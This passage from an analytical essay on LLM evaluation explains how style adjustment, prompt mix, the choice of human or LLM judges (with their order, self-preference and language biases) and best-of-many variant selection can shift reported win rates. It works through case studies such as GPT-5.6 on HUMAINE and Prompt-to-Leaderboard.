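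Both errors can affect the same model. If a new model is more thorough than its predecessor and also more cheerful, style control may remove credit for the thoroughness but not for the cheerfulness. The adjusted win rate could be above or below what content alone would produce. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together. A large difference between the two suggests that presentation might matter, but the true contribution of content need not lie between them.

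### Rewriting both models' answers

To separate presentation from content, an evaluator could have a third model rewrite both models' answers in one style, with the same layout and neutral tone, keeping every claim and caveat but dropping any praise of the user. Judges would see either the original pair or the rewritten pair, chosen at random. If the new model won 60% of the original comparisons and 54% of the rewritten ones, presentation would seem to account for about six of its ten percentage points above an even split.

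Researchers have already used parts of this design on LLM judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined why judges favour their own answers by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. The favouritism weakened but did not disappear, which suggests that some of it was a response to content.

The evaluator would have to check that the rewriting did not alter the content. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), people compared 320 research ideas with rewritten versions and judged that 93.1% had kept their scientific substance. The remaining 7% could matter when a lead is only a few points. If rewriting blurs the differences between two answers, it will push the win rate towards 50%, and the evaluator will attribute the change to style when it came from lost content. The evaluator can test for this by having the third model also rewrite each answer in its original style.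 If the new model's lead shrinks even then, the rewriting itself is causing some of the drop.

Swapping the styles gives a more direct estimate. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Comparison | Wins for the new model's content |
|---|---|
| New content in the new style, against old content in the old style | 60% |
| New content in the old style, against old content in the new style | 52% |

Content and style both favour the new model in the first row, but they favour opposite sides in the second. The log-odds for the two rows are 0.405 and 0.080. If the two effects add, as style control assumes, content contributes half the sum of these log-odds, or 0.243, and style contributes half the difference, or 0.163. On its own, the better content would win 56% of the time and the more popular style 54%.

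The evaluator could also run the test separately for short and long conversations. On Compar:IA, an extra standard deviation of bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one question, but by only 3.1% when they had asked more. Formatting may matter less once a voter has seen more of what a model can do, or the difference may reflect the kinds of questions that lead to longer conversations, since voters choose whether to continue. Randomly changing the formatting within each group would show whether it influences votes less in longer conversations.

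Length needs different treatment, because a rewriter can't always equalise it without changing the content. If the new model makes eight points and its predecessor makes five, the rewriter would have to cut three points or add padding. It is better to leave the lengths unequal and ask experts whether the three additional points are correct and useful. If they are, the votes they attract reflect an improvement in the model, even though a style-control regression would attribute some of those votes to length.

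## How the choice of prompts changes the result

An evaluator can turn a model's lead into a deficit by changing the questions, even if the models and the judges stay the same. Suppose a new model wins 70% of comparisons on coding prompts and 45% on everyday ones. If 80% of the prompts are about coding, its overall win rate is

0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 45% = 65%

If only 3% are about coding, it is

0.03 × 70% + 0.97 × 45% ≈ 46%

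On an Elo-style scale, the first result is a 108-point lead and the second is a 30-point deficit. The two models have equal win rates when coding makes up 20% of the prompts.

The order can flip only because the new model leads in one category and trails in the other. An overall win rate always lies between the lowest and highest category win rates. If a model leads in every category, changing the mix of those categories can shrink its lead but not reverse it.

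### GPT-5.6 on HUMAINE

OpenAI released Sol, the flagship model of its GPT-5.6 family, on July 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, compared with 47.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol also ranked first on an index of coding tests in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026).

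A day after the launch, the GPT-5.6 family looked much weaker on HUMAINE, Prolific's leaderboard. In *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, Bhatia (2026) reported results from more than 2,000 UK and US participants, who compared the new models blind with others in nearly 2,900 conversations. Participants judged four aspects of each conversation and chose an overall winner. The table shows where the new models ranked among 54 models.

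| Model | Overall | Task performance | Communication style | Trust and ethics | Interaction fluidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 38 | 35 | 38 | 34 | 39 |
| Terra | 27 | 14 | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| Luna | 36 | 33 | 35 | 33 | 33 |

Three older OpenAI models ranked higher: GPT-5.2 Chat was 11th, GPT-5.4 was 16th and GPT-5.5 was 19th. Win rates against GPT-5.2 Chat, calculated from the models' fitted ratings, were 43% for Terra, 36% for Luna and 33% for Sol. Each new model had only about 1,100 comparisons, which Bhatia considers enough to place it in a tier but not to fix its exact rank. Still, Sol's 33% is equivalent to a deficit of about 123 rating points, too large for a few points of sampling error to explain.

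HUMAINE's participants choose their own topics and rarely choose coding. When Prolific classified about 116,000 conversations in June, about half were requests for information, another large share concerned personal advice and decisions, and fewer than 3% were requests for technical help. At that rate, each new model would have had at most about 33 technical comparisons. A win rate based on 33 votes has a margin of error of about 17 points, so HUMAINE can't show whether Sol is better than its predecessors at coding.

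### What the prompt mix leaves unexplained

Bhatia gives the shortage of technical prompts as one reason for the family's low ranks. The shortage explains why Sol got little credit for its coding, but not why it lost so many everyday conversations. Even if Sol had won every technical comparison with GPT-5.2 Chat, it would have won only about 31% of the rest, given its overall win rate of 33%. On that assumption, technical prompts would have had to make up about 28% of the mix for the two models to tie.

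GPT-5.5 also counts against this explanation. It scored higher than Luna on the coding index, 76.4 to 74.6, yet ranked 17 places above it on HUMAINE, where both models answered the same everyday questions. Evidently, a model can be good at technical work and still do well in everyday conversation.

Bhatia's second reason is that everyday questions are too easy. Across the leaderboard, about four in ten votes on task performance were ties. When both models can plan a trip competently, participants have to choose on some other basis, such as which was nicer to talk to.

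The choice of prompts can hide a real gap in capability. Suppose the new model succeeds wherever the old one does, and also on some prompts where the old one fails. Judges always prefer an answer that succeeds to one that fails, but when both succeed or both fail, they choose the new model only 45% of the time because they prefer the old one's manner. If the test includes few prompts on which only the new model succeeds, its win rate can be below 50% even though it is more capable.

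| Prompts | Only the new model succeeds | Calculation | New model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 4% | 4% + 96% × 45% | 47% |
| Hard | 30% | 30% + 70% × 45% | 62% |

The new model is more capable on both kinds of prompt, but it loses on the everyday ones because they seldom require its extra capability.

A tie on task performance shows only that the participant saw no difference. If two itineraries look equally good but one sends the traveller to a museum on a day it's closed, a participant who doesn't check will call it a tie. Some of the four in ten may be cases where the models differed in capability and the participant didn't notice. Experts could estimate how many by checking a sample of the tied answers.

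Easy prompts also can't fully explain Sol's low rankings. Sol ranked 35th on task performance and 38th on communication style. If participants had found its everyday work as good as other models' and disliked only its manner, it should have ranked much higher on task performance than on style. In 199 direct contests between Terra and Sol, participants who picked a side chose Terra 74% of the time on task performance but only 61% of the time on communication style. Participants thought Terra did everyday tasks better, even though it is the weaker model on most of OpenAI's tests.

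Those task ratings may partly reflect how much participants liked a model overall. Prolific found that a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in participants' ratings, which suggests that the ratings depended heavily on one general impression. But a general impression would tend to make the two percentages similar, and Terra's lead was clearly larger on tasks.

### Brevity, engagement and flattery

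The participants' comments suggest another explanation, that the new models' answers were too short. One wrote that Sol's answers were "ok" but "quite brief", while the other model's were "very in-depth". Shortness alone is unlikely to be the cause, because longer answers had no advantage on HUMAINE overall, and missing content is more plausible. In an automated analysis of the conversations, Terra ranked third of 54 for completeness, and Bhatia describes it as the only one of the three to combine directness with completeness. If Sol left out things people needed, it lost partly because of the content of its answers, and the questions were hard enough to reveal a difference.

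Prolific reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, get top marks for completeness and helpfulness but land in the bottom half of the preference ranking. It says they lack engagement, meaning how well a model keeps a conversation going. Among the new models, Terra ranked 25th for engagement, Luna 35th and Sol 36th, almost the same as their overall ranks. This fits Prolific's explanation, but it covers only three models, and an LLM scored the engagement.

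The three models were also the least sycophantic that Prolific had measured. Bhatia concludes that this did not hurt them, although Prolific's own analysis found that sycophancy gave models a small advantage. That advantage is too small to explain most of Sol's deficit, because a drop from 50% to 33% would require a difference in sycophancy of more than six standard deviations.

The models may not have run at the same settings on both tests. Sol's score on the coding index was for "max" reasoning effort, but Bhatia does not give the setting used on HUMAINE.

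Prolific could separate these explanations by randomly assigning participants a coding task or an everyday one and running each model at the same setting for both. If Sol beat GPT-5.2 Chat on coding and lost on everyday tasks, the prompt mix would explain much of the difference between the benchmarks and the leaderboard. If Sol lost on both, the more likely cause would be its answers or what these participants value.

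### Two launches that reported categories

OpenAI has sometimes published win rates by category. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and had human trainers compare its answers blind with GPT-4o's on difficult, open-ended prompts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

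The difference in mathematics reflected ability rather than evaluators' taste. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, o1-preview solved 44.6% of problems on a single attempt, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. A single average over all the categories could have shown a comfortable lead for o1-preview, even though someone who mostly needed help with those language tasks would have paid more and waited longer for answers that people liked no better. If most of the prompts had been language tasks, the average could have hidden one of the largest improvements in mathematical ability of that period.

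In February 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5, a larger model that did not reason before answering, with GPT-4o in the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports win rates of 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0%, which DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* lists as creative, professional and everyday use. Their average is 59%.

The average is less misleading here, because GPT-4.5 led GPT-4o in all three categories. Any mix of the three would give GPT-4.5 a win rate between 56.8% and 63.2%. But its lead was about 94 rating points on professional queries, roughly twice its lead on creative ones, so a business had more reason to pay for it than a novelist did. GPT-4o could still have been ahead on some kinds of work within a category as broad as "professional."

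Neither set of win rates came with the number of comparisons behind it.

### The same model with and without thinking

Models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what a change of prompts has exposed. SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's leaderboard, allows a cleaner comparison because it included three Claude models in two versions each, both built on the same underlying language model. One version answered immediately, and the other used extended thinking to work through the problem first.

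In September 2025, the thinking version had the lower score in all three cases. The last column shows each gap as an expected win rate.

| Model | Score without thinking | Score with thinking | Expected win rate for the thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1094 | 1067 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1066 | 1039 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1075 | 1033 | 44% |

These scores include Scale's style adjustment, which penalizes slow loading and so puts the thinking versions at a disadvantage. Without the adjustment, the two versions of Opus 4.1 tied for second place and the two versions of Opus 4 tied for sixth, while Sonnet 4 ranked fifth without thinking and seventh with thinking. The adjustment created much of the thinking versions' deficit, but thinking had no consistent benefit even in the raw votes.

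When Scale sorted the contests by difficulty, the thinking versions won more often on the harder prompts, but there were too few of those to affect the ranking. Coding made up 12.4% of Showdown's prompts and reasoning 4.0%, and an LLM rated most prompts as answerable with a high-school or undergraduate education. The overall scores mostly reflected how rarely these users asked for anything that needed extended thinking, so they don't show that it has no value.

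### A ranking for each prompt

One solution is to rank the models separately for each kind of prompt, but this takes many votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts involved SQL, so collecting the 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes needed for a stable ranking would take around a million votes in total. A ranking for one kind of SQL query would take even more.

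Their alternative is to train a language model to predict the ranking from the prompt. They took small open models, of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and removed the final layer, which normally chooses the next word. The new final layer produced one Bradley–Terry strength for each of 130 AI models. They then trained the whole system on up to 1.5 million Arena votes, adjusting it so that the strengths it gave for each prompt made the recorded vote more probable. For any prompt x, the trained system predicts

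probability that A beats B = σ(θ_A(x) − θ_B(x))

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, except that the strengths now depend on the prompt. The system does not take the models' answers as input. It can rank models on a prompt that nobody has voted on because votes on similar prompts are informative about it.

A company could run its own past prompts through the system and average the predicted win rates. Averaging the strengths instead can give the wrong win rate. Suppose model A is ahead by 4 units of strength on one prompt and behind by 1 on another. Its predicted win rates are 98% and 27%, which average 63%, but its average lead of 1.5 units corresponds to a win rate of 82%. Frick and colleagues turn such averages into a leaderboard by simulating votes on the chosen prompts and fitting a single set of strengths to those votes. In two test categories, 100 to 250 prompts were enough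 for a ranking close to the best obtainable from the data.

The researchers tested the predictions on 41,507 votes left out of the training. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin flip, and taking the prompt into account improved the predictions further, by several times as much. This is strong evidence that an overall rating leaves out much of what decides a vote.

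Similar differences appeared between models from the same developer. The system predicted that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, would do much better than GPT-4o on arithmetic and much worse on a suspenseful horror story. It rated the larger o1 about equal to the cheap GPT-4o-mini on some creative tasks.

In January 2025, Frick and colleagues used the predictions in a router, a program that sends each prompt to whichever model the system ranks highest for it. They entered on Arena four versions that chose among 34 models, and collected 8,616 comparisons. All four scored above Gemini-exp-1206, the best single model they could choose. The top version led it by 25 points, an expected win rate of about 54%, though part of its lead over the other routers was probably luck. If one model had been the best choice for every prompt, no router could have beaten it.

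The router also did well on LiveBench's 1,000 questions, which have known answers. The 7-billion-parameter version scored higher than any of the models it chose from. It had learned something from Arena's votes about which model was likely to be right on which question. This supports a limited form of the capability view, in which preferences can reveal what a model is good at as long as the analyst doesn't average them over unrelated prompts.

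The predictions are still about how Arena's voters would choose. A law firm that submits its own contracts gets a ranking weighted towards contracts, but based on the preferences of people who may have no legal training. The firm could check the ranking by having its lawyers compare a few hundred pairs of answers.

### Is any prompt mix general?

Developers often want to claim that a new model is better in general, but to do so they have to decide how much each kind of prompt should count. The most natural choice is to weight prompts by how often people ask them, but this varies by site. Technical help accounts for less than 3% of conversations on HUMAINE, while coding alone accounts for 12.4% of prompts on Showdown. The two sites define their categories differently, which may explain part of the gap. Arena (2026) describes its main text leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat". By late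 November it had over 9.2 million votes on 427 models, but more votes on everyday chat don't make the ranking a better guide to other uses.

Another option is to give more weight to difficult prompts, where capable models have more chance to outperform others. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an early attempt. LMSYS scored a million Arena prompts by how many criteria on a list they met, and made a separate leaderboard from the roughly 20% that met at least six. This leaderboard is a better test of the limits of a model's ability, but it is little guide to how well the model handles the other 80% of prompts.

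Evaluators can also weight prompts by economic value, which is roughly the idea behind GDPval's choice of occupational tasks. The three approaches can rank the same two models differently. The new model from the start of this section wins 70% of coding comparisons and 45% of everyday ones. Suppose an office sends 900 everyday prompts and 100 coding prompts a week. A good answer saves one minute on an everyday prompt and 30 minutes on a coding prompt. Half of the coding prompts and 5% of the everyday prompts are hard, and within each category the win rate is the same for hard and easy prompts.

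| How prompts count | Weight on coding | New model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt equally | 10% | 47.5% |
| Hard prompts only | 53% | 58% |
| By minutes saved | 77% | 64% |

The office's staff would prefer the old model's answer more often than not, but the new model wins on the prompts that account for most of the time. Neither figure is the true general win rate. Weighting by minutes can also mislead, because a judge may prefer an answer that saves no more time than the other.

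Rankings based on benchmarks also depend on which capabilities the evaluator includes. Sol led Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' coding index but was a point behind it on the company's general index. That win rates depend on the choice of prompts is therefore not a reason to think that votes measure only taste.

A developer can avoid choosing weights if its new model leads in every category, as GPT-4.5 did. Otherwise it can publish the win rate for each category and let customers apply their own weights. Deciding how finely to divide the categories takes judgement. In June 2026, after an analysis of more than 250,000 prompts, Arena split up even its web-development leaderboard because the combined ranking hid important differences between models.

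Finer categories make noise a problem again. Suppose a new model has a true win rate of 55% in each of ten categories, and the developer collects 100 votes in each. The model has about a 76% chance of appearing to be behind in at least one category. A customer who sees a single bad category needs its confidence interval before deciding to stay with the old model.

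## How the choice of judge changes the result

A different judge may pick a different winner even when the prompts and answers stay the same. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* used five LLM judges to re-judge 4,000 Arena battles between nine models. Human voters had ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine. Two of the judges, the newer Anthropic models Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, ranked it fourth.

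The table compares each LLM judge with the voters. The middle column counts the pairs of models that the judge ranked in the opposite order to the voters, calculated from the published correlations. The last column covers the 23 pairs on which the voters had a clear favourite. It shows how often the judge also had one, and how often the two favourites matched.

| LLM judge | Pairs in the opposite order (of 36) | Clear favourites that matched the voters' |
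|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Small, cheap models from Anthropic and Google came closest to the voters' judgments. The larger Anthropic models may have given more weight to correctness than the voters did, but the experiment did not test this. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

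### The public, experts and LLM judges

Arena's visitors vote for free, and they usually wrote the prompt, so they know what they wanted and whether the answer fits their situation. But they often miss factual errors. Each pair of answers gets only one vote, so nobody knows how often two visitors would agree.

Experts can catch errors if they have time to check. The two Berkeley students who re-judged early Arena votes agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Each comparison took about 12 minutes, including written reasons on five criteria, and cost around $5 at $25 an hour, though doctors or lawyers would charge far more.

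An LLM judge can read a long answer in full and may have information that a voter lacks, but its only information about the user's situation is what the prompt reveals. The roughly 60,000 LLM verdicts collected for *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cost only $157, or about half a cent to judge a pair in both orders, which is a thousandth of what the annotators cost.

LLM judges tend to agree with each other more than with people. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 judges and measured agreement using kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.46 among the five best judges, compared with 0.28 between those judges and the human annotators. A second LLM judge's agreement with the first is therefore weak evidence of what people would choose.

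### Differences between people

Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how HUMAINE's participants judge, which suggests that a win rate doesn't depend heavily on which demographic groups vote. The 1% comes from a narrow measure, how much people write in their optional comments, but other measures gave similar results. Demographic groups differed by only about a percentage point in how often they showed each style of judging.

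Demographics can still decide a close contest. Suppose 52% of UK participants and 48% of US participants prefer a new model. The model would win in the UK and lose in the US, even though knowing someone's country would barely help to predict their vote. On HUMAINE, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three or four places higher on average among US participants, while Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models rank higher among UK participants by a similar margin.

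Prolific found much larger differences when it sorted votes by the kind of judgment behind them. In about 42% of votes, the participant favored the same model on nearly all of the four aspects. In 41%, some aspects decided the choice and the rest were ties. In the other 17%, the participant chose one model overall but preferred the other on at least one aspect. Prolific then divided these three groups further, for example by separating votes decided by communication style from votes decided by task performance. For the pairs of models that participants compared most often, a model's share of wins varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between types of judgment.

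This does not show that different people would produce a 40-point difference, because Prolific worked out the types from the same ratings. If model A is friendlier and model B is more useful, A might win 65% of the votes based on style and 35% of those based on usefulness, a gap of 30 points. The same gap would appear even if every participant were equally likely to vote on style in one conversation and on usefulness in the next, because the sorting partly selects votes by what each model is good at.

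Some evidence suggests that the types of judgment also reflect lasting differences between people. Participants who had made one type of judgment were 2.7 times as likely to make it again as chance would predict. Among participants with at least five comparisons, Prolific identified five types of evaluator. The largest group, about 40%, usually picked a winner on a few aspects and rated the rest as ties. To learn how much a win rate depends on the mix of evaluators, Prolific would have to identify each person's type before the vote. It is now giving former participants psychological questionnaires that might make this possible.

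Prolific also tried to predict which model a participant would choose from the conversations alone. Its best predictors were right about 66% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Having an LLM read both conversations and predict the winner changed the accuracy by only about a point, even when it also saw the participant's past reasoning. The remaining third of votes could be noise, or they could depend on things the predictors can't detect, such as whether the advice suited the person's life. Prolific would need to have people judge the same conversations twice to find out, and it hasn't done so. (It suspects a link with the single factor that explains 65% of the variation in ratings, but a share of variation and a share of correct guesses are not comparable.)

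Given the 66% ceiling, an LLM judge that matches 65% of individual human votes may be close to the limit for votes like these. The ceiling doesn't make win rates unreliable, since an evaluator can measure a 55% preference precisely without being able to predict any one vote.

### Order bias

Many LLM judges favour whichever answer they see first. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, their 12 judges kept the same verdict 64.8% of the time on average. The judges picked whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. The share of verdicts that stayed the same ranged from 87% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 31% for a small Qwen model.

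*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* used Phi-4 as the judge. Phi-4 gave the same verdict in 77% of matches when the order of the continuations was reversed, and it preferred the first continuation 58.1% of the time. Together, these figures imply that it chose the first position both times in about 19% of matches and the second position both times in about 3%, so most of the changed verdicts came from a preference for the first position.

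Judges also change some of their verdicts when they compare the same answers again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. The answers were deliberately close in quality. Newer judges are steadier, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports rates of 6–8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

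Yagubyan also reports that one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions (72%). This is doubtful evidence of order bias, because Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials and GPT-4o-mini still gave the same verdict at least 96% of the time on half the questions. The 72% may partly reflect a preference for one model's answers. A clearer test compares how often a judge reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped with how often it does so on an exact repeat. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) reports this comparison for judges of edited images. One judge, Qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% on an exact repeat.

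The usual remedy for order effects is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. When they conflict, this method doesn't show which answer is better, so the win rate depends on how those pairs are counted. Suppose order decides 35% of comparisons and the new model wins 60% of the rest. Counting the conflicting pairs as ties gives a win rate of 56.5%, while dropping them gives 60%. Closely matched models will produce many such pairs, since order matters most when the answers are similar in quality. *What Proves You Wrong* also points out that the two verdicts on a pair aren't independent, so counting them separately would double the apparent sample size.

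### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Mikhailov and colleagues measured it as how much more often a judge chose a related model's answers than the annotators and unrelated judges did. Nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a related model showed a self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than human voters do.

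A judge's preference for its own answers may be partly deserved, because a strong model's answers often are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, concluded that stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, but that it did harm when the judge's own answer was wrong. A model that makes a mistake when answering a question may well repeat it when judging other answers.

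Self-preference may not cancel out when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor, even though both belong to the same family, because the judge may be much closer to one of them. In the *PRIMEAPE* experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and marked down those of an older OpenAI model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, by 7.0. If the same pattern held in a direct comparison between the two, GPT-4o-mini would gain a large advantage from being the judge. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the two models answered in different languages and the figures come from comparisons with many rivals.

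A developer that uses its new model as the judge therefore risks measuring the model's preference for its own writing. Using another developer's model, as Artificial Analysis did when it had Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge Anthropic's Sonnet models, removes the obvious conflict but does not guarantee neutrality. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models, but scored Anthropic's about 25 points higher than human voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's models about 10 points lower than the voters did. Evaluators have to measure a judge's bias because they can't reliably infer it from who developed the judge.

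### Language bias

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in English and 14 other languages. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two judges did little better than guessing. When only one answer was in English, most judges favoured it, as shown by their higher accuracy when the English answer was correct.

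One explanation is that a judge prefers text familiar to it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. In their example, a judge compared English and Chinese answers. The correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge still leaned towards English when the difference in perplexity was the same.

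A new model and its predecessor will usually both answer in the user's language, so a judge's preference for English will seldom favour either one. The bigger risk is that the judge gives near-random verdicts in languages it handles badly, which would pull the win rate towards 50% and hide a real improvement. This may matter little for more widely used languages, since the judges in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* agreed with Arena's voters about as well on non-English battles as on English ones.

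### Sensitivity to wording

Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan tried a second wording on ten questions with both judges, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran a much larger test, with 880 items and 25 judges. Each judge saw every item four times, twice with each of two wordings, so the researchers could subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency from the effect of the new wording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary from 1 to 5, at about three times the next largest. Two of the other tasks asked for a choice between two texts, so win rates may be less sensitive to wording than ratings are. (The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark. It always put the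 correct text first, so a judge that always chose the first one would have got a perfect score.)

Many individual verdicts can change without much effect on the win rate. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, to 500 mathematics and coding prompts. Repeating the test changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts. But the changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point on a scale where 50 is an even split. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes and moved the score by half a point.

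Another change to the instructions did alter the result. The default instructions were for GPT-4.1 to write its own answer first, check for errors and explain its reasoning. When Yorke asked for only the verdict, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 53.5 to 49.4, so it no longer led. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, and a few verdicts reversed. A developer could have published either score and truthfully named GPT-4.1 as the judge.

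A larger lead can survive a change of judge or instructions. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with a new method and an older one, using two LLM judges from different developers and three wordings of the instructions. The new method won with every combination. Its win rate was 67.3–75.0% for writing book reviews and 50.1–56.0% for describing music, even though the two judges often disagreed about individual pairs (kappas of 0.46 and 0.52). The result for book reviews is reassuring, but the lowest figure for music is almost an even split, so the new method may have little or no advantage there. Because no people took part, these checks can't rule out a bias that both judges share.

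### Using judges from several developers

Judges from different developers may still share biases, which a majority vote can't cancel out. In the *PRIMEAPE* experiment, the majority vote of the five best judges matched the annotators slightly less well than the best single judge did. When one of the five was wrong by the annotators' standard, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. (Each comparison had only one annotator, so some of these shared errors may have been the annotator's.)

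In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, whether a second judge reduced errors depended on which judges were combined. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 of the 23 clear pairs and got the same pair wrong, so requiring them to agree removed no errors. Pairing GPT-6 Luna with either of them removed most of Luna's errors, but left a verdict on only eight of the 23 pairs. Without human votes, an evaluator couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

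### Calibrating a judge against people

A better remedy is to have people judge a random sample of the same comparisons and use the difference to correct the LLM's result. Suppose an LLM judges 10,000 comparisons and prefers the new model in 61% of them. On its own this looks very precise, with a 95% interval of 60% to 62%. People then judge 500 of the comparisons, chosen at random, without seeing the LLM's verdicts:

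| | People chose the new model | People chose the old model |
|---|---|---|
| LLM chose the new model | 240 | 60 |
| LLM chose the old model | 35 | 165 |

In this sample, the LLM chose the new model 300 times (60%) and people chose it 275 times (55%). The LLM therefore overstated the new model's win rate by five points, and the corrected estimate is

61% − 5 points = 56%

The margin of error is now about 3.8 points, because the correction uses only 500 human votes. Those votes alone would have given 55% plus or minus 4.4 points. Adding 10,000 LLM verdicts reduced the margin about as much as 150 more human votes would have.

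The gain is small because the LLM and the people disagreed on 19% of the sample. If they had disagreed on more than about a quarter, this correction would have been less precise than using the human votes alone. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is common with a new flagship model, since few available judges will be more accurate than it is.

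The developer also can't safely reuse the five-point correction for its next model. The results on self-preference show that a judge's bias depends on whose answers it is reading, so each new comparison needs its own human sample. And the correction only adjusts the LLM's win rate to match the one from the human sample. If the people in that sample overlook factual errors, the corrected win rate will reflect that.

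Arena has trained a model on millions of its visitors' votes to predict how they would choose. Arena says this model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges and can rank a new model in under an hour, while human votes take days. For models released after its training data ended, its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the one from human votes. It picked the right winner more than 90% of the time when two models were over ten rating points apart, and ten points corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%. This makes it a good substitute for Arena's voters but not an independent check on them, because it was trained to predict their preferences.

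### When a lead depends on the judge

Suppose the public prefers the new model 60% of the time, but experts prefer it only 52%. With 100 votes from each group, a gap of eight points could easily be chance. The groups may also have seen different prompts or handled ties differently. If the gap remains after both groups judge enough of the same answers under the same rules, it reflects a difference in what they notice or value.

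The experts may have spotted errors that the public missed, in which case the public's 60% overstates the improvement. Or the new model may explain things more clearly, which is a real improvement for beginners but matters little to someone who already knows the subject. If only experts prefer the new model, it may have improved at something most people never ask for or can't assess.

When an LLM prefers the new model and people don't, the LLM may be biased or the people may have missed something. To help find out which, experts could check the 95 comparisons in the calibration example where the LLM and the people disagreed, without knowing who preferred each answer. If the experts mostly side with the people, the developer should report 56% instead of 61%. If they mostly side with the LLM, 56% still describes what people prefer, but it understates how much better the new model's answers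 are.

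## What happens when developers optimise for votes

Developers can also raise a win rate by testing many variants of a model and releasing the one that scores best, or by training a model to give the answers that voters reward. Choosing the best-scoring variant can produce a lead that shrinks when new people vote. Training usually produces a more lasting lead because it changes the answers themselves, but the new answers may be more useful or just easier to like.

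### Picking the best of many variants

If a developer tests ten equally good variants of a new model on Arena, each with a standard error of 10 rating points, the highest of the ten ratings will by chance be, on average, 1.54 standard errors, or about 15 points, above the true value. The predecessor's rating usually rests on many more votes and has little of this error, so nearly all of the 15 points will look like a lead.

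The table shows how the excess grows with the number of variants. The last column is for a smaller test, in which each variant is judged against an equally good predecessor in 100 independent comparisons.

| Variants tested | Average excess in the best rating | Average win rate of the best variant in the smaller test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 6 points | 53% |
| 10 | 15 points | 58% |
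| 27 | 20 points | 60% |
| 50 | 22 points | 61% |

Fifteen rating points correspond to a win rate of only 52%. A difference that small can decide first place on a leaderboard, but it can't explain a 70% win rate over a predecessor. In a small in-house test, though, a developer could get a 58% win rate without improving the model.

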